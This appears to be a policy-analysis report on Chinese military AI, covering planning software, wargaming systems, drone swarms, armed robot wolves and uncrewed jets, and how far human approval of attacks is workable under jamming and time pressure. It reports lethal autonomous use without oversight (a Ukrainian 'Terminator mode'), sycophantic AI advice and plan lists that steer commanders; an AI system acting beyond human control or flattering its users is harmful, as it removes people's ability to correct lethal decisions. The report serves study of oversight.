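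The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports instead that the AI made decisions 43 percent faster than experienced commanders. This describes software that decides by itself, whereas the first result describes software that helps people decide, which fits a tool that works like a staff officer. Neither figure measures whether the decisions were good, and the software may fail to recall one vital fact in ten, which could be the location of a minefield. CW Pakistan's headline is also too strong, because the researchers had built the system into a command platform, which does not establish that any battalion uses it.

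Other systems learned from wargames. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* (Chang, 2026), an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, describes Battle Skull, which the same university trained on games between people and games it played against itself. At a national contest in 2020, its second version coordinated a fleet's air defenses without human instructions and tricked its opponent into wasting ammunition. Prophet, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, beat a team of senior staff officers by a wide margin in 2017. By 2025, the national contest had separate events for human-machine teams and for algorithms. Chang also writes that Battle Skull took part in the PLA's Joint Sword-2024 exercise, but cites only an online commentary.

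Chang points out that the PLA has very little combat data, so its models may fit the game too closely. If missiles hit 80 percent of the time in the game but only 40 percent of the time in combat, software that plays itself a million times will learn to rely on them more than it should.

Language models are newer to war games. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested one from Zhipu and judged its strategic reasoning to be at an early stage. Models have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to what the PLA could use now.

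In the training that *PLA Daily* reports, AI plays the enemy. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (Zhang, Li and Mao, 2026) describes a Rocket Force brigade fighting a simulated drone. The commander classified the drone as a threat and ordered jamming, but the jamming failed and the drone came within a kilometer. Software also measured which teams reacted slowly, but a person gave the orders. The article is publicity for the brigade, so it is better evidence of the approved roles for AI and people than of how well the training works.

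### Joint human-machine decisions

Chinese writers expect future wars to involve what they call joint or collaborative human-machine decision-making. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) traces the idea through *PLA Daily* and other Chinese publications. Xu Chunlei and two co-authors imagine a "command brain" that extends the commander's own. Li Minghai of the National Defense University would leave creative, high-level decisions to people and computation to machines, which are fast and precise and don't tire. But Li also thinks AI might eventually make strategic decisions without human involvement.

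The most detailed safeguards in Iida's survey come from Yuan Yun and two co-authors, who wrote in *PLA Daily* in April 2019. They would give AI different powers at three levels of command:

| Level | Decisions | Role of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tactical | Selecting targets and permitting attacks | Central, with command authority in tasks such as air and missile defense |
| Campaign | Planning operations and allocating resources | Partial authority |
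| Strategic | Starting and ending combat, and controlling weapons that could kill large numbers of people | Support only |

This article shows that the newspaper's insistence on human command can still allow software to permit attacks. It reserves final authority over strategy for people, and at the tactical level it calls for them to command directly only in politically sensitive cases, for special objectives and in complex surroundings. These exceptions are hard to apply because somebody has to recognize them first. If an air defense system has ten seconds to respond to an approaching aircraft, the software would have to work out that the aircraft might be American, and therefore politically sensitive, before it could hand the decision to an officer.

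The idea was still current in August 2026, when InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, described two articles in the journal *China Military Science*. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, called for algorithms to create optimal plans and for AI to automate decisions in real time. In the other, researchers proposed strengthening human-machine decision-making and using algorithms to help commanders develop their plans. Zhu's proposal goes further, but it requires someone to define what makes a plan optimal before software can find one.

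### How a list of options can fix the choice

Suppose a general wants to stop enemy reinforcements from landing at a port. Planning software generates 10,000 plans and scores each by the chance that no ship will unload in the next six hours. It shows the general the three highest-scoring plans, all of them missile strikes on the docks. Blocking the harbor channel would spare the dockworkers, but it would take eight hours, so that plan scores badly and the general never sees it. The top-scoring strike has a score of 87 percent and a note that the opportunity will pass in four minutes.

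The general can reject all three plans but has no time to develop a fourth. The engineer who set the six-hour limit and left dockworkers out of the score has influenced the attack more than the general has, and may have made those choices years earlier without thinking of this port. The order of the plans matters too, because the general will probably read the first most carefully and may read only that one.

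Researchers are working on this selection step. *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme* (Jiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways for software to recommend operational plans, including AI methods based on search, reasoning and learning. The survey is evidence of active research, but it does not show that any such system is in service.

Human staffs also narrow the options, so a general who receives three plans from a colonel hasn't seen the rejected ones. But the general can ask why nobody suggested blocking the channel, and may know from experience that this colonel always prefers missiles. Software could offer something similar if its designers made it list the rejected plans and the reasons they were rejected. Checking whether it provides that list would be a better test of human control than checking whether the general had to press a button.

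People also tend to accept a machine's advice when they should question it, a tendency called automation bias. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns that stress may make such biases worse, and that organizations can rely too much on decision-support systems because they seem easy to use. Fear of having to justify a refusal also encourages people to accept the advice, because a general who follows the 87 percent plan and loses the port can point to the score. If the general had mentioned a preference for missiles, the list might also reflect sycophancy, which Liu reported that *PLA Daily* had warned about.

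CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when, where and in what context their forces may use such a system. This would keep the software out of situations it was not built for but would not restore the missing plan.

### Whether anyone could check 10,000 scenarios

A commander who spent one minute on each of the Xi'an team's scenarios would need about 167 hours, or nearly seven full days. Checking a sample is more realistic. If the commander's staff examined 300 scenarios chosen at random and found no serious errors, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a hundred were seriously wrong. That would take five hours at the same pace, but up to 100 seriously wrong scenarios could remain.

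Checking a sample of scenarios would also be a poor way to catch an error that looks reasonable in every one. If the software wrongly assumes that a certain bridge can carry tanks, the tanks will cross it in all 10,000 battles, and no scenario in the sample will look wrong. An engineer who knows the bridge could find the mistake in a minute by reading the list of assumptions. The staff could also write its own plan before looking at the software's, which would give it some chance of noticing an option the software missed.

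These checks might take a few hours. The software saves almost two days, according to the Xi'an team's figures, so a commander would have time for the checks unless the enemy had similar software and was willing to attack without checking.

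## Drone swarms and robot wolves

The operator of a drone swarm may have less than a second to check a target, while officers at headquarters may have hours to check a plan. The drones in a swarm share information and coordinate, so one person can direct far more of them than a pilot could steer. In early 2026 Chinese state television showed two large swarms and a pack of armed four-legged robots that it called wolves. It reported that a person must confirm the wolves' attacks, but an engineer in the same coverage announced that a swarm was about to carry out "an autonomous strike".

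### Atlas and the 200-drone swarm

On March 25, 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV showed the Atlas swarm system, made by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group (CETC). It consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the broadcaster's English summary, reports that each launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds to keep them safely apart. Launching all 48 therefore takes 47 × 3 = 141 seconds, so the first drones must circle for over two minutes if the whole group is to attack together. The summary also reports that one operator can control up to 96 drones, which would take two launch vehicles.

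The crew can choose the launch order. Drones with cameras might go first to find targets, or drones with jammers might clear the way for those with explosives. In the demonstration, the testers placed three similar-looking vehicles on a range, and Atlas had to destroy the command vehicle. An engineer, Zhang Wei, announced that the swarm had "autonomously identified" it. Footage from one drone's camera then showed the drone closing in, and it hit the target.

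On January 20 CCTV reported a test of the other, larger swarm, in which the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had one soldier control more than 200 fixed-wing drones. Software assigned the tasks and switched drones between reconnaissance, diversion and strikes (Morris, Gao and Cheng, *PLA Watch*, 2026). The researchers had trained the software in a simulator and in real flights, according to DroneXL (2026). The claim that one soldier can control so many drones comes from the PLA itself (Rediff, *One operator, 200 drones*, 2026).

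The number of drones shown on Chinese television has hardly changed in five years. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter 2025), a study for the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organization, cites a 2020 Chinese report of a CETC test in which a truck launched 48 drones. In May 2021, CCTV showed a CETC launcher for up to 200. If there has been much progress since then, most of it must be in the software, which is difficult to show on television.

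The PLA has issued a purchase request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, which suggests that its interest in such ratios extends beyond television coverage.

### How a swarm divides its work

Hundreds of drones can fly together without being a swarm. In a light show, each one follows a route that somebody wrote beforehand, and if one falls out of the sky the others leave a gap. A swarm has to rearrange itself. The broadcasts did not explain the software that does this, but engineers often use a method that resembles an auction. Combined with what viewers saw of Atlas, it might work like this:

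1. **The operator sets the task.** The operator marks an area on a map and specifies the target, such as a command vehicle.
2. **The drones take up roles.** In FindTube's *Inside China's Drone Swarm*, an English transcript of the broadcast, the upper drones contain the area, the middle ones search and circle, and the lower ones wait in reserve.
3. **They combine what they detect.** One drone's software gives a 70 percent chance that a truck is the command vehicle. Another drone, looking from the side, gives 80 percent. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent, the combined chance is about 90 percent.
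4. **They bid for the attack.** Each drone with explosives calculates a cost from its distance and remaining battery power, then sends that number to the others. A drone three kilometers away beats one five kilometers away, and both programs accept the result.
5. **One drone attacks while another watches.** If the attacker misses or the enemy shoots it down, the remaining drones hold another auction, and a reserve drone fills the gap.

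The system could easily require human approval between steps 4 and 5, with the winning drone circling until the operator agreed. But the auction works just as well without that pause, so the drones' ability to divide tasks doesn't show who approves the attack.

The 90 percent figure in step 3 is also somewhat doubtful, because two drones running the same software will tend to make the same mistakes.

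### When jamming cuts the links

A swarm uses radio to communicate with its operator, pass messages between drones and receive satellite navigation signals. Losing each of these has different consequences.

The operator's link is usually the easiest to jam because it is the longest. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. At the same transmitting power, a signal from a drone 200 meters away is 10,000 times stronger than one from an operator 20 kilometers away. A jammer may therefore block the operator's signal but not the signals between drones, so the swarm could keep coordinating when the operator can no longer control it.

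If the drones also lose contact with one another, they can fall back on shared rules. For example, a rule might assign the leftmost drone to the leftmost vehicle, the next drone to the next vehicle, and so on. The drones can then divide four trucks among themselves without communicating. But if smoke hides one truck from one of the drones, that drone counts the trucks differently, and two drones may attack the same truck while another truck escapes.

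Without satellite navigation, a drone can compare the ground below with a stored map or estimate its position from its own movements, though errors in those estimates build up as it flies. With an error of 1 percent of the distance flown, a drone would be 200 meters from its estimated position after 20 kilometers. If an officer had authorized attacks only within a set area, the drone could attack a house outside that area while its records showed the house inside.

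Several Chinese teams say they are working on these problems. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the National University of Defense Technology, claimed that the 200-drone swarm can resist jamming. A team at Northwestern Polytechnical University tested an algorithm meant to keep a swarm hunting despite jamming, but only in simulation. DroneXL (2026) doubts that the algorithm would perform as well in combat, where sensors break, but takes the intention seriously. That seems right, since a simulation is fairly good evidence of what the designers want but poor evidence that a swarm can survive jamming.

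It is unclear from the accounts of Atlas and the 200-drone swarm whether an armed drone that loses contact with its operator flies home, circles until the link returns, or attacks.

### Hawks, pigeons and small targets

Some swarm rules are based on animal behavior, Chin (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons with Learning from Hawks, Coyotes*. Engineers at Beihang University in Beijing, which does a great deal of military aviation research, simulated drones modeled on hawks against drones modeled on pigeons. The hawk drones look for the most vulnerable opponent, and the pigeon drones try to get away. eWeek's *China’s Military Labs Build 'Apex Predator' Drones, Robot Packs* describes Chinese swarms that can hunt weak targets on one mission and hide on another.

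To use such a rule, software has to express vulnerability as a number. A drone might score one point for every 100 meters between it and its nearest companion, and one for every 10 percent that its speed falls below the group's. A drone that trails by 300 meters and flies 20 percent too slowly would score five, and the hawks would attack it first. This is sensible against other drones, but it could be terrible on land, where a truck that has fallen behind its column may be carrying the wounded and a soldier who has stopped moving may be trying to surrender.

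Simulated hawk drones also face easier conditions than real ones, because they only have to beat programmed escape tactics and their cameras don't ice up.

Another Beihang project deals with defense. An application in Reuters' 2025 survey of patents and tenders proposes using DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions against "low, slow, small" targets, military shorthand for drones and light aircraft. Fast, automatic action has a good case against drones, because a small attack drone flying at 150 kilometers an hour covers a kilometer in 24 seconds, and destroying it usually kills nobody. But a light aircraft may have a pilot, so the software would have to tell the two apart before anyone could safely let it fire by itself.

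Reuters also saw about two dozen tenders and patents for drones that could recognize targets, track them and fly in formation with little human intervention. These tasks come before an attack, so the drones might still need an operator's permission to fire.

### Six-tenths of a second per target

Suppose each of the 96 drones in an Atlas swarm proposes one target a minute, and the operator has to approve every attack:

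60 seconds / 96 proposals = 0.625 seconds per proposal

With 200 drones the figure falls to 0.3 seconds. Nobody could check a target that quickly.

This calculation somewhat overstates the operator's workload, because some of the drones carry cameras or jammers, others wait in reserve, and several may report the same truck. If the software merges the 96 proposals into 12 different vehicles, the operator has five seconds for each. That might be enough to notice a red cross on a roof, but not to find out why a van is parked behind a school. The army would need 48 operators to give each of the 96 proposals 30 seconds, and the swarm would no longer save much manpower.

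The calculation also depends on the number of targets. If all 96 drones are attacking one warship, the operator approves one target and may have several minutes to do it, so requiring human approval is fairly easy. It is harder when a swarm looks for many small targets at once, as it would above a defended beach or a city.

The obvious way out is to approve a group of attacks together. Suppose the operator studies a map for two minutes and then permits attacks on any armored vehicle inside a two-kilometer square for the next ten minutes. The drones find and destroy 40 vehicles:

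120 seconds / 40 attacks = 3 seconds per attack

This is nearly five times as long as 0.625 seconds, but the operator has not looked at any of the 40 vehicles, and group approval does not require it. If the software is right 95 percent of the time, it will have misidentified about two of them, perhaps a bulldozer and a harvester. An operator with 0.625 seconds for each vehicle would probably have missed those errors too.

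The time limit can also mislead the operator. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometers an hour crosses the square in three minutes, so the traffic inside it at the end may be entirely different from what the operator saw at the start. A smaller square, a shorter period and a well-defined type of target would help. "Tank", for example, leaves the software less to interpret than "enemy vehicle".

Group approval turns the swarm into an autonomous weapon, like the hypothetical weapon whose officer drew a box on a map. China's proposal at the United Nations would accept such a swarm as long as the operator could recall the drones, but jamming could prevent a recall.

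Chinese military writers seem comfortable with this kind of control. *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, describes a PLA model called "human-set intent, machine-executed operations". In this model, commanders set the objectives and limits, and machines carry out the tasks and rearrange themselves as they take losses. But judging by its title, the article cited for the phrase is about foreign militaries, so the phrase may describe what Chinese officers see abroad more than what the PLA has adopted.

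### Robot wolves and dogs

Norinco, the state-owned arms manufacturer, makes the robot wolves. They are similar to but heavier than commercial robot dogs such as the Unitree Go2, which has appeared in PLA exercises with a rifle on its back. Asia News Network's *China’s robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026), a China Daily article, lists three models: Yuxue for attack, Anying for reconnaissance and Jidi for carrying supplies. They climb stairs, run at up to 15 kilometers an hour, carry 25 kilograms and work for at least two hours on a battery. Their weapons, which include automatic rifles, grenade launchers and very small missiles, can hit targets several hundred meters away.

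A robot wolf finds its way with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses to build a three-dimensional map. It also has ordinary and heat-sensing cameras. Singleton and colleagues cite Chinese reports that an onboard Huawei chip combines the lidar and camera data, and that within about 150 meters of enemy positions a wolf can quickly detect a target, track it and prepare to fire.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations* reports, from a CCTV documentary, that the robot wolves can identify and aim at targets by themselves but need human confirmation to strike. eWeek's *China Unveils Rifle-Armed Robot Dog ‘Wolf Packs’ for AI Warfare* reports the same rule, quoting the South China Morning Post. According to the China Daily article, which is the most explicit, the robots are supposed to send information to their controllers after locking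 on, then wait for permission to fire.

The rule is much more practical for wolves than for Atlas. A soldier in charge of three wolves, each making one proposal a minute, has 20 seconds for each decision. The soldier is also nearby and may be able to see the building. Wolves move among Chinese infantry, so a robot that fired at every armed person would soon kill Chinese soldiers. An infantryman has a reason to shoot early because he may die if he hesitates. That reason doesn't apply to a wolf, because the army loses only a machine if the wolf waits too long and the enemy destroys it.

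But those 20 seconds may shrink in practice. Soldiers can direct the pack by voice, with a special glove or with a control stick on their rifles. A soldier using the stick is probably in a fight and may glance at the picture from the robot for a second between looking for cover and shooting at someone else. A controller in a truck behind the lines would be less distracted but would know less about the street.

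Norinco also makes the P60, an uncrewed ground vehicle that it unveiled in February 2025. According to Reuters, the P60 uses DeepSeek and can perform combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometers an hour. DeepSeek's best-known models generate text, which is a slow way to steer at that speed, so the model more likely interprets orders or plans routes while other software drives. Combat support can mean hauling ammunition, and Reuters doesn't say that the P60 selects or attacks targets.

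### What a broadcast can prove

The Atlas footage is good evidence that CETC has a vehicle that launches drones, and that at least one of the drones hit a vehicle on a test range. It is weaker evidence that the software can recognize a target. With three vehicles on the range, a program that chose at random would be right a third of the time. Five correct choices in a row would be far more convincing, because the chance of that happening at random is 1 in 243. The footage shows only one success, and developers may have trained the software on those same three vehicles.

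The footage also does not establish how the whole swarm behaves. CCTV+'s list of shots ends with an animation of a drone swarm, so some of the footage does not show real drones.

Zhang Wei's announcement also leaves unclear how much of the attack was "autonomous". The list of shots includes an operator at work. The operator may have approved the attack before Zhang spoke, leaving the drone to fly to the target autonomously, or may only have been watching.

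The claim of human confirmation has the same weakness. Film of a soldier pressing a button would show that a robot wolf can operate with human confirmation, but not that it is unable to fire without it. Norinco could have built the firing circuit to need a signal from the controller, made confirmation a setting that a technician can switch off, or left the requirement to the soldiers' instructions. All three would look the same on television, but only the first would still require confirmation if soldiers were ordered to skip it.

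Norinco and the broadcaster have reasons to mention the rule in any case. It matches what Chinese diplomats say about human control, and the company is promoting the wolves abroad, where some buyers will want to hear that the robots don't fire on their own. CGTN's *China's machine 'wolf pack' unveiled for urban combat* (2026), from the international arm of state television, says the wolves can "carry out precise strikes" and does not mention confirmation, but it is only a few sentences long, so the omission probably means little.

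Accounts differ on whether CETC claims that its drones can already operate without human control or is only aiming for this. Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, quotes CETC's engineers as saying that the drones know how to complete a mission together "even with zero signal" and "operate entirely on their own without human controls". In the rough FindTube transcript, the narrator introduces nearly the same words with "the goal is". Tom's Hardware also describes "large-scale full autonomy" as a goal of the researchers. In Chinese, whether a sentence describes a fact or an aim often depends on context, and two of the three accounts present full autonomy as an aim.

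CETC's later assessment supports that reading. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), a Global Times article, summarizes what the company wrote in September about the state of Chinese swarms. CETC called swarms of identical drones mature and said they could recover by themselves from losses, interference and broken communications, but that mixed swarms of aircraft, ground vehicles and boats still struggled in such conditions. It said that small targets against a cluttered background remained difficult, as did inventing new tactics against an opponent who fights back. The company also complained that the industry paid too much attention to hype, and said that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat.

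CETC's assessment is more believable because the manufacturer admits to weaknesses, although it also has an interest in more funding for the unsolved problems. If the assessment is roughly right, a swarm of identical drones could already continue an attack after losing its operator, but the combined force without human control is still some way off.

### Landing on Taiwan and fighting in cities

Much of the Chinese writing on swarms is about Taiwan. In 2020, authors at the National University of Defense Technology divided an island landing into three phases and assigned drones to each, as Ditter describes. During the crossing, swarms would watch for the enemy and deliver supplies. At the beach, they would lure enemy radars away from the main force, jam them and attack hidden strongholds. Further inland, they would clear obstacles, find targets for long-range weapons and carry out the most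 dangerous attacks. Only a few of these jobs involve drones killing people. The authors admitted that Chinese research on swarms was still theoretical.

In July 2021 CCTV showed an amphibious brigade of the 73rd Group Army using a drone swarm at the head of a landing exercise. The drones were small and had rotors, unlike those of Atlas. A Chinese journal later reported that some scouted, some jammed signals and some crashed into targets.

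In 2024, PLA researchers simulated a blockade of an island shaped roughly like Taiwan, using only uncrewed forces. Most of the drones were aircraft too large to launch from a truck like Swarm-2. Beyond a certain number and variety, adding more or better drones did not necessarily improve the result. The study is about which machines could carry out the blockade, and Ditter's summary of it contains nothing about who would approve the attacks.

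Swarms appeal to planners partly because they can overwhelm a ship's defenses. Chinese authors often cite an American simulation in which eight drones attacked a destroyer with the Aegis air-defense system, and an average of 2.8 got through. Such an attack works best if the drones arrive together. If an operator took five seconds to approve each of 96 separate targets, the last attack would begin about eight minutes after the first, and the defenders could deal with the drones a few at a time. Requiring approval for each attack would therefore deprive a swarm with many targets of some of the surprise and concentrated force that make it useful.

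The PLA seems to want to use robot wolves in cities. Singleton and colleagues describe exercises in which wolves armed with rifles patrol mock towns ahead of the infantry while drones watch from above. Chinese reports also mention a formation in which two wolves advance and a third stays in reserve. Wu Peixin, a defense commentator, told China Daily that the robots reduce casualties, need no rest and are "unaffected by battlefield fear".

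This argument has some merit. Frightened soldiers sometimes shoot civilians who come around a corner, while a robot can hold its fire, even when shot at, until a person works out who is there. But that benefit depends on the robot waiting for a person to confirm the target. Otherwise, the robot has to tell a fighter from a resident with a kitchen knife or a man carrying a length of pipe, in poor light and from knee height. Group approval would be especially dangerous in a city because families may be sheltering anywhere inside the permitted area.

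Radio is also unreliable in cities, even without jamming, because concrete walls weaken signals. A robot wolf that enters a cellar may lose contact with its controller just as it encounters someone, and under the stated rule it could not then fire. Singleton and colleagues find that open PLA writing covers what the machines can do much more than how to keep human oversight reliable at speed and with poor communications. Lim's count of *PLA Daily* articles is compatible with that finding, since an army can often repeat that the commander decides while seldom discussing what happens when the commander's radio fails.

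### Lessons from jamming in Ukraine

Chinese specialists have watched jamming defeat drones in Ukraine. One article that Ditter cites, from a Norinco journal, describes a Russian electronic gun that blocks satellite navigation and mobile phone signals. Other specialists plan how the PLA would defend against swarms. In one scheme, jammers start interfering with a swarm when it is 200 kilometers away and continue until it arrives, and the defenders also use missiles, lasers and guns as it approaches. Another article says a swarm is "limited or even useless" once its communications fail. Officers who plan such defenses will expect an enemy to jam the PLA's swarms too.

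That pressure may also have led Ukraine to test fully autonomous drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Once someone switched the mode on, the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The report remains unconfirmed. If it is true, a democracy with Western backers was willing to try such a weapon while fighting for survival, and it would be surprising if the PLA were much more restrained in a war it feared losing.

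Militaries can counter jamming without making drones fully autonomous. Both armies in Ukraine have flown drones that trail a thin optical cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The cable limits range and can snag, and it would be unworkable for a swarm of 96 drones, but it might suit a robot wolf entering a cellar. Alternatively, an operator can see and choose a target while the radio link still works, then let software steer the drone over the last few hundred meters. Hosford found a small Chinese company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, that advertises a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" for small attack drones. Such a module could guide a drone to a target that a person had chosen, or select the target itself.

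The stated rule of confirmation is therefore believable for the wolves as Norinco describes them, because it hinders them little and protects Chinese soldiers. It would be harder to follow in a city full of jammers. For Atlas, neither the English summary nor the transcript of the broadcast mentions such a rule. One operator for 96 drones could hardly confirm each target if there were more than a few, so the operator would more likely approve targets by area or type.

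### From the test range to the units

Most of these systems have appeared only in tests or exhibitions. The wolves have come closest to regular military use.

| System | Most advanced public appearance | Who operated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas | Test range, March 2026 | CETC engineers |
| 200-drone swarm | Test, shown in January 2026 | A PLA university |
| Small rotor drones | Landing exercise, July 2021 | An army brigade |
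| Hawk and pigeon drones | Simulation | Beihang University |
| P60 | Unveiling, February 2025 | Norinco |
| Robot wolves | Landing and street-fighting exercises, 2025 and 2026 | PLA troops |

The wolves also took part in the Beijing parade of September 2025. In July 2026 state television released a clip of a wolf carrying a soldier's rocket launcher in a landing exercise, according to China.com's *机器狼扛单兵火箭筒硬核画面首次公开* (2026). The clip came from a promotional film, so it is better evidence that troops have the robots to train with than that they would use them this way in combat. Exercises also don't show how many wolves the PLA owns, because a brigade could borrow a few for filming.

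Some units are still experimenting. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* describes a CCTV report from April 2026 in which troops in Tibet evaluated a four-legged robot with a device that projects disorienting sound to drive people out of hiding. The sound is not itself used to kill, but it may expose people to another weapon.

There is little evidence that the PLA routinely uses swarms. Morris and colleagues report that drone warfare is now part of the PLA's annual training requirements. But in their example from January 2026, a navy unit used several attack drones to play the enemy while its ships practiced shooting them down. The exercise shows that the PLA expects to face massed drones, but such an exercise does not require the drones to coordinate with one another. CETC said in September that China was moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use, which suggests that the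 shift was incomplete.

Three days before the Zhuhai air show in December 2026, Norinco expert Ben Chi told state radio that the company's three robot wolves from the previous show had grown into a full pack with a "wolf den". In China Media Group's *中国机器狼又进化了* (2026), Ben described the sensors and the choice of rifles, rockets or a light missile, but did not mention who gives permission to fire. Foreign customers may eventually find out, because an army that buys the wolves will need a manual, which will have to explain what the robot does when nobody answers its request to fire.

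## Uncrewed combat aircraft and undersea vehicles

The controller of a robot wolf may be standing in the same street as the machine, but an officer directing an uncrewed jet may be a hundred kilometers behind it, and a navy may be unable to communicate with an undersea vehicle for hours or days. China displayed uncrewed jets and undersea vehicles at a military parade in Beijing on September 3, 2025, and more of the aircraft at the Zhuhai air show, which opened on December 7, 2026.

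### What China had in 2020

Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, surveyed what outsiders knew at the time and found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully matched the PLA's own dictionary definition of an AI weapon. The air force was still exploring how drones and crewed aircraft might work together. The navy had tested undersea gliders and other small vehicles, and fully autonomous submarines seemed to be a long-term goal.

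Kania expected the PLA to keep people in or on the loop in the near term, mainly because the technology was not good enough to do without them. It was harder to predict what the PLA would do if waiting for a person became a liability in battle.

Kania also warned that a drone's appearance doesn't show how much it does by itself and how much an operator controls remotely. A senior Chinese missile designer, for example, described future cruise missiles that could combine three modes, letting a commander control the missile in real time, fire and forget it, or give it extra tasks in flight.

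### The jets in Beijing and Zhuhai

The defense publisher Janes counted seven new types of uncrewed aircraft at China's Victory Day parade. Chen's *China Unveils New UCAV, CCA Designs In Victory Day Parade* classed two of them as uncrewed combat aircraft and two as collaborative combat aircraft, also called loyal wingmen, which fly with and support a crewed fighter. The Zhuhai show had more than 3,000 pieces of equipment, about a tenth of them new, according to China Military Online's *Naval Equipment to Steal the Show at Airshow China 2026* (2026). The table covers the main jets that might fly with crewed fighters.

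| Aircraft | Size | Role | Status | What is public about control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GJ-11 | Over 10 tons at takeoff | Strikes on land and sea targets, reconnaissance | The air force flies it and has used live weapons in training | Human operators carried out its first live strike |
| GJ-21 | Over 10 tons at takeoff | Naval version of the GJ-11 | Trials aboard a ship | Chinese experts expect it to team with crewed fighters |
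| FH-97A | Apparently larger than the American XQ-58A Valkyrie drone | Air combat, ground attack, electronic surveillance | Flight tests | The maker says a person must authorize an engagement |
| "Type A" and "Type B" (analysts' nicknames) | About the size of China's J-10 fighter | Probably air combat | Prototypes or detailed mock-ups | Unknown |
| Light dual-mode fighter | A light fighter | Air combat and ground attack | Display models | It would come in crewed and uncrewed versions |

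The GJ-11 has made the most progress. *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) reports that China has publicized the drone's first live-fire strike and its flights with J-16 and J-20 fighters. In Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026), the commentator Zhang Xuefeng says the drone achieved combat capability the moment its munitions hit the target. That is a low standard, because a single hit in training does not show that the drone could survive modern air defenses.

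The GJ-21 is at an earlier stage. In October 2026, it took off from and landed on the *Sichuan*, a new amphibious assault ship with a catapult. Guo and Liu (2026) call the drone "operational" in their headline, *China's GJ-21, world's first operational large armed reconnaissance stealth UAV*, but they describe a first test and say the ship will continue testing drones. The dual-mode fighter exists only as models so far, which Fan and Liang (2026), in *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept*, saw at Zhuhai.

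The status of the parade aircraft is more disputed. Major General Wu Zeke, one of the parade's organizers, said beforehand that all the equipment would be in active service. Aita (2025), in *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power*, a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, relied partly on this claim to conclude that a stealth drone shaped like the FH-97 was very probably entering mass production. But *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* (2025), from the American defense news site TWZ, notes that mock-ups have appeared regularly at major Chinese parades. The article found no public evidence that units were using Type A or Type B in any meaningful way, although both carried an air force brigade's serial numbers. Ditter wrote after the parade that the readiness of the new drones was "still very much up for debate".

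Evidence from 2026 favors the skeptics. In November, the commentator Song Zhongping told Global Times that genuine wingmen, with AI advanced enough for air combat, were still under development and "not yet a reality". Simpler drones that take detailed orders from a fighter's crew could still be in service, so Song's remark does not completely contradict Wu's. *China's FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the FH-97A was also still in flight tests when it reached Zhuhai, though it is unclear whether this is the drone Aita saw.

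Liang (2026), in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*, reports that the Chinese analyst Fu Qianshao could see neither a weapons bay nor a camera window on another drone at Zhuhai. Fu suggested that it might be a wingman, a reconnaissance aircraft or a target for other aircraft to shoot at. If an expert can't tell a drone's role from its airframe, photographs are unlikely to show who would authorize it to fire.

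### How a pilot directs an uncrewed jet

The most likely control post for the drones is the J-20S, a two-seat version of China's J-20 stealth fighter. In Aita's description, AI would help the person in the rear seat process information and control several drones in real time. The drones would fly ahead into the most dangerous airspace while the fighter stayed well behind. They could scout, act as decoys, mark targets, jam and attack air defenses.

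Chinese accounts give this outline but don't describe the procedure in the cockpit. In a hypothetical mission, the rear-seat officer marks a stretch of coast on a screen and orders two drones to search it for air-defense radars. The drones' software plans the routes, keeps the aircraft apart and flies them, because the officer couldn't steer two jets by hand while following a battle. One drone detects a radar and sends the radar's position and a picture to the fighter, where software compares them with data from other sensors. The officer approves an attack. The drone then chooses its angle of approach, drops a bomb and reports the result.

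In this version, machines do the flying and most of the searching, but the officer still approves the target. The officer may also have a reasonable amount of time. Suppose four drones detect two aircraft each, at a distance of 200 kilometers, and the two sides fly toward each other at 250 meters a second. The distance shrinks by 500 meters a second, so it takes 200 seconds to fall to 100 kilometers, which is roughly the range Aita gives for a missile displayed with the FH-97. With eight aircraft to consider:

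200 seconds / 8 aircraft = 25 seconds per aircraft

This is 40 times as long as the operator of the 96-drone Atlas swarm would have for each proposal, though the time would be much shorter if the enemy appeared at close range.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft*, Fu explains that one pilot would be too busy to handle the two-seat J-20S's extended functions in real air combat. US Air Force officials, by contrast, say tests show that a single F-22 pilot can comfortably direct up to six drones. A two-person Chinese crew directing the same number could give each drone more attention. The second seat may also mean that China's software needs more human help.

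Radio communication is a greater difficulty. A fighter is much closer to its drones than a distant ground station would be, so its link to them would be harder to jam. But an enemy can use radio transmissions to locate the aircraft that sent them, and a stealth fighter that transmits constantly loses some of its stealth. Its crew therefore has a reason to communicate rarely and to give the drones permission in advance.

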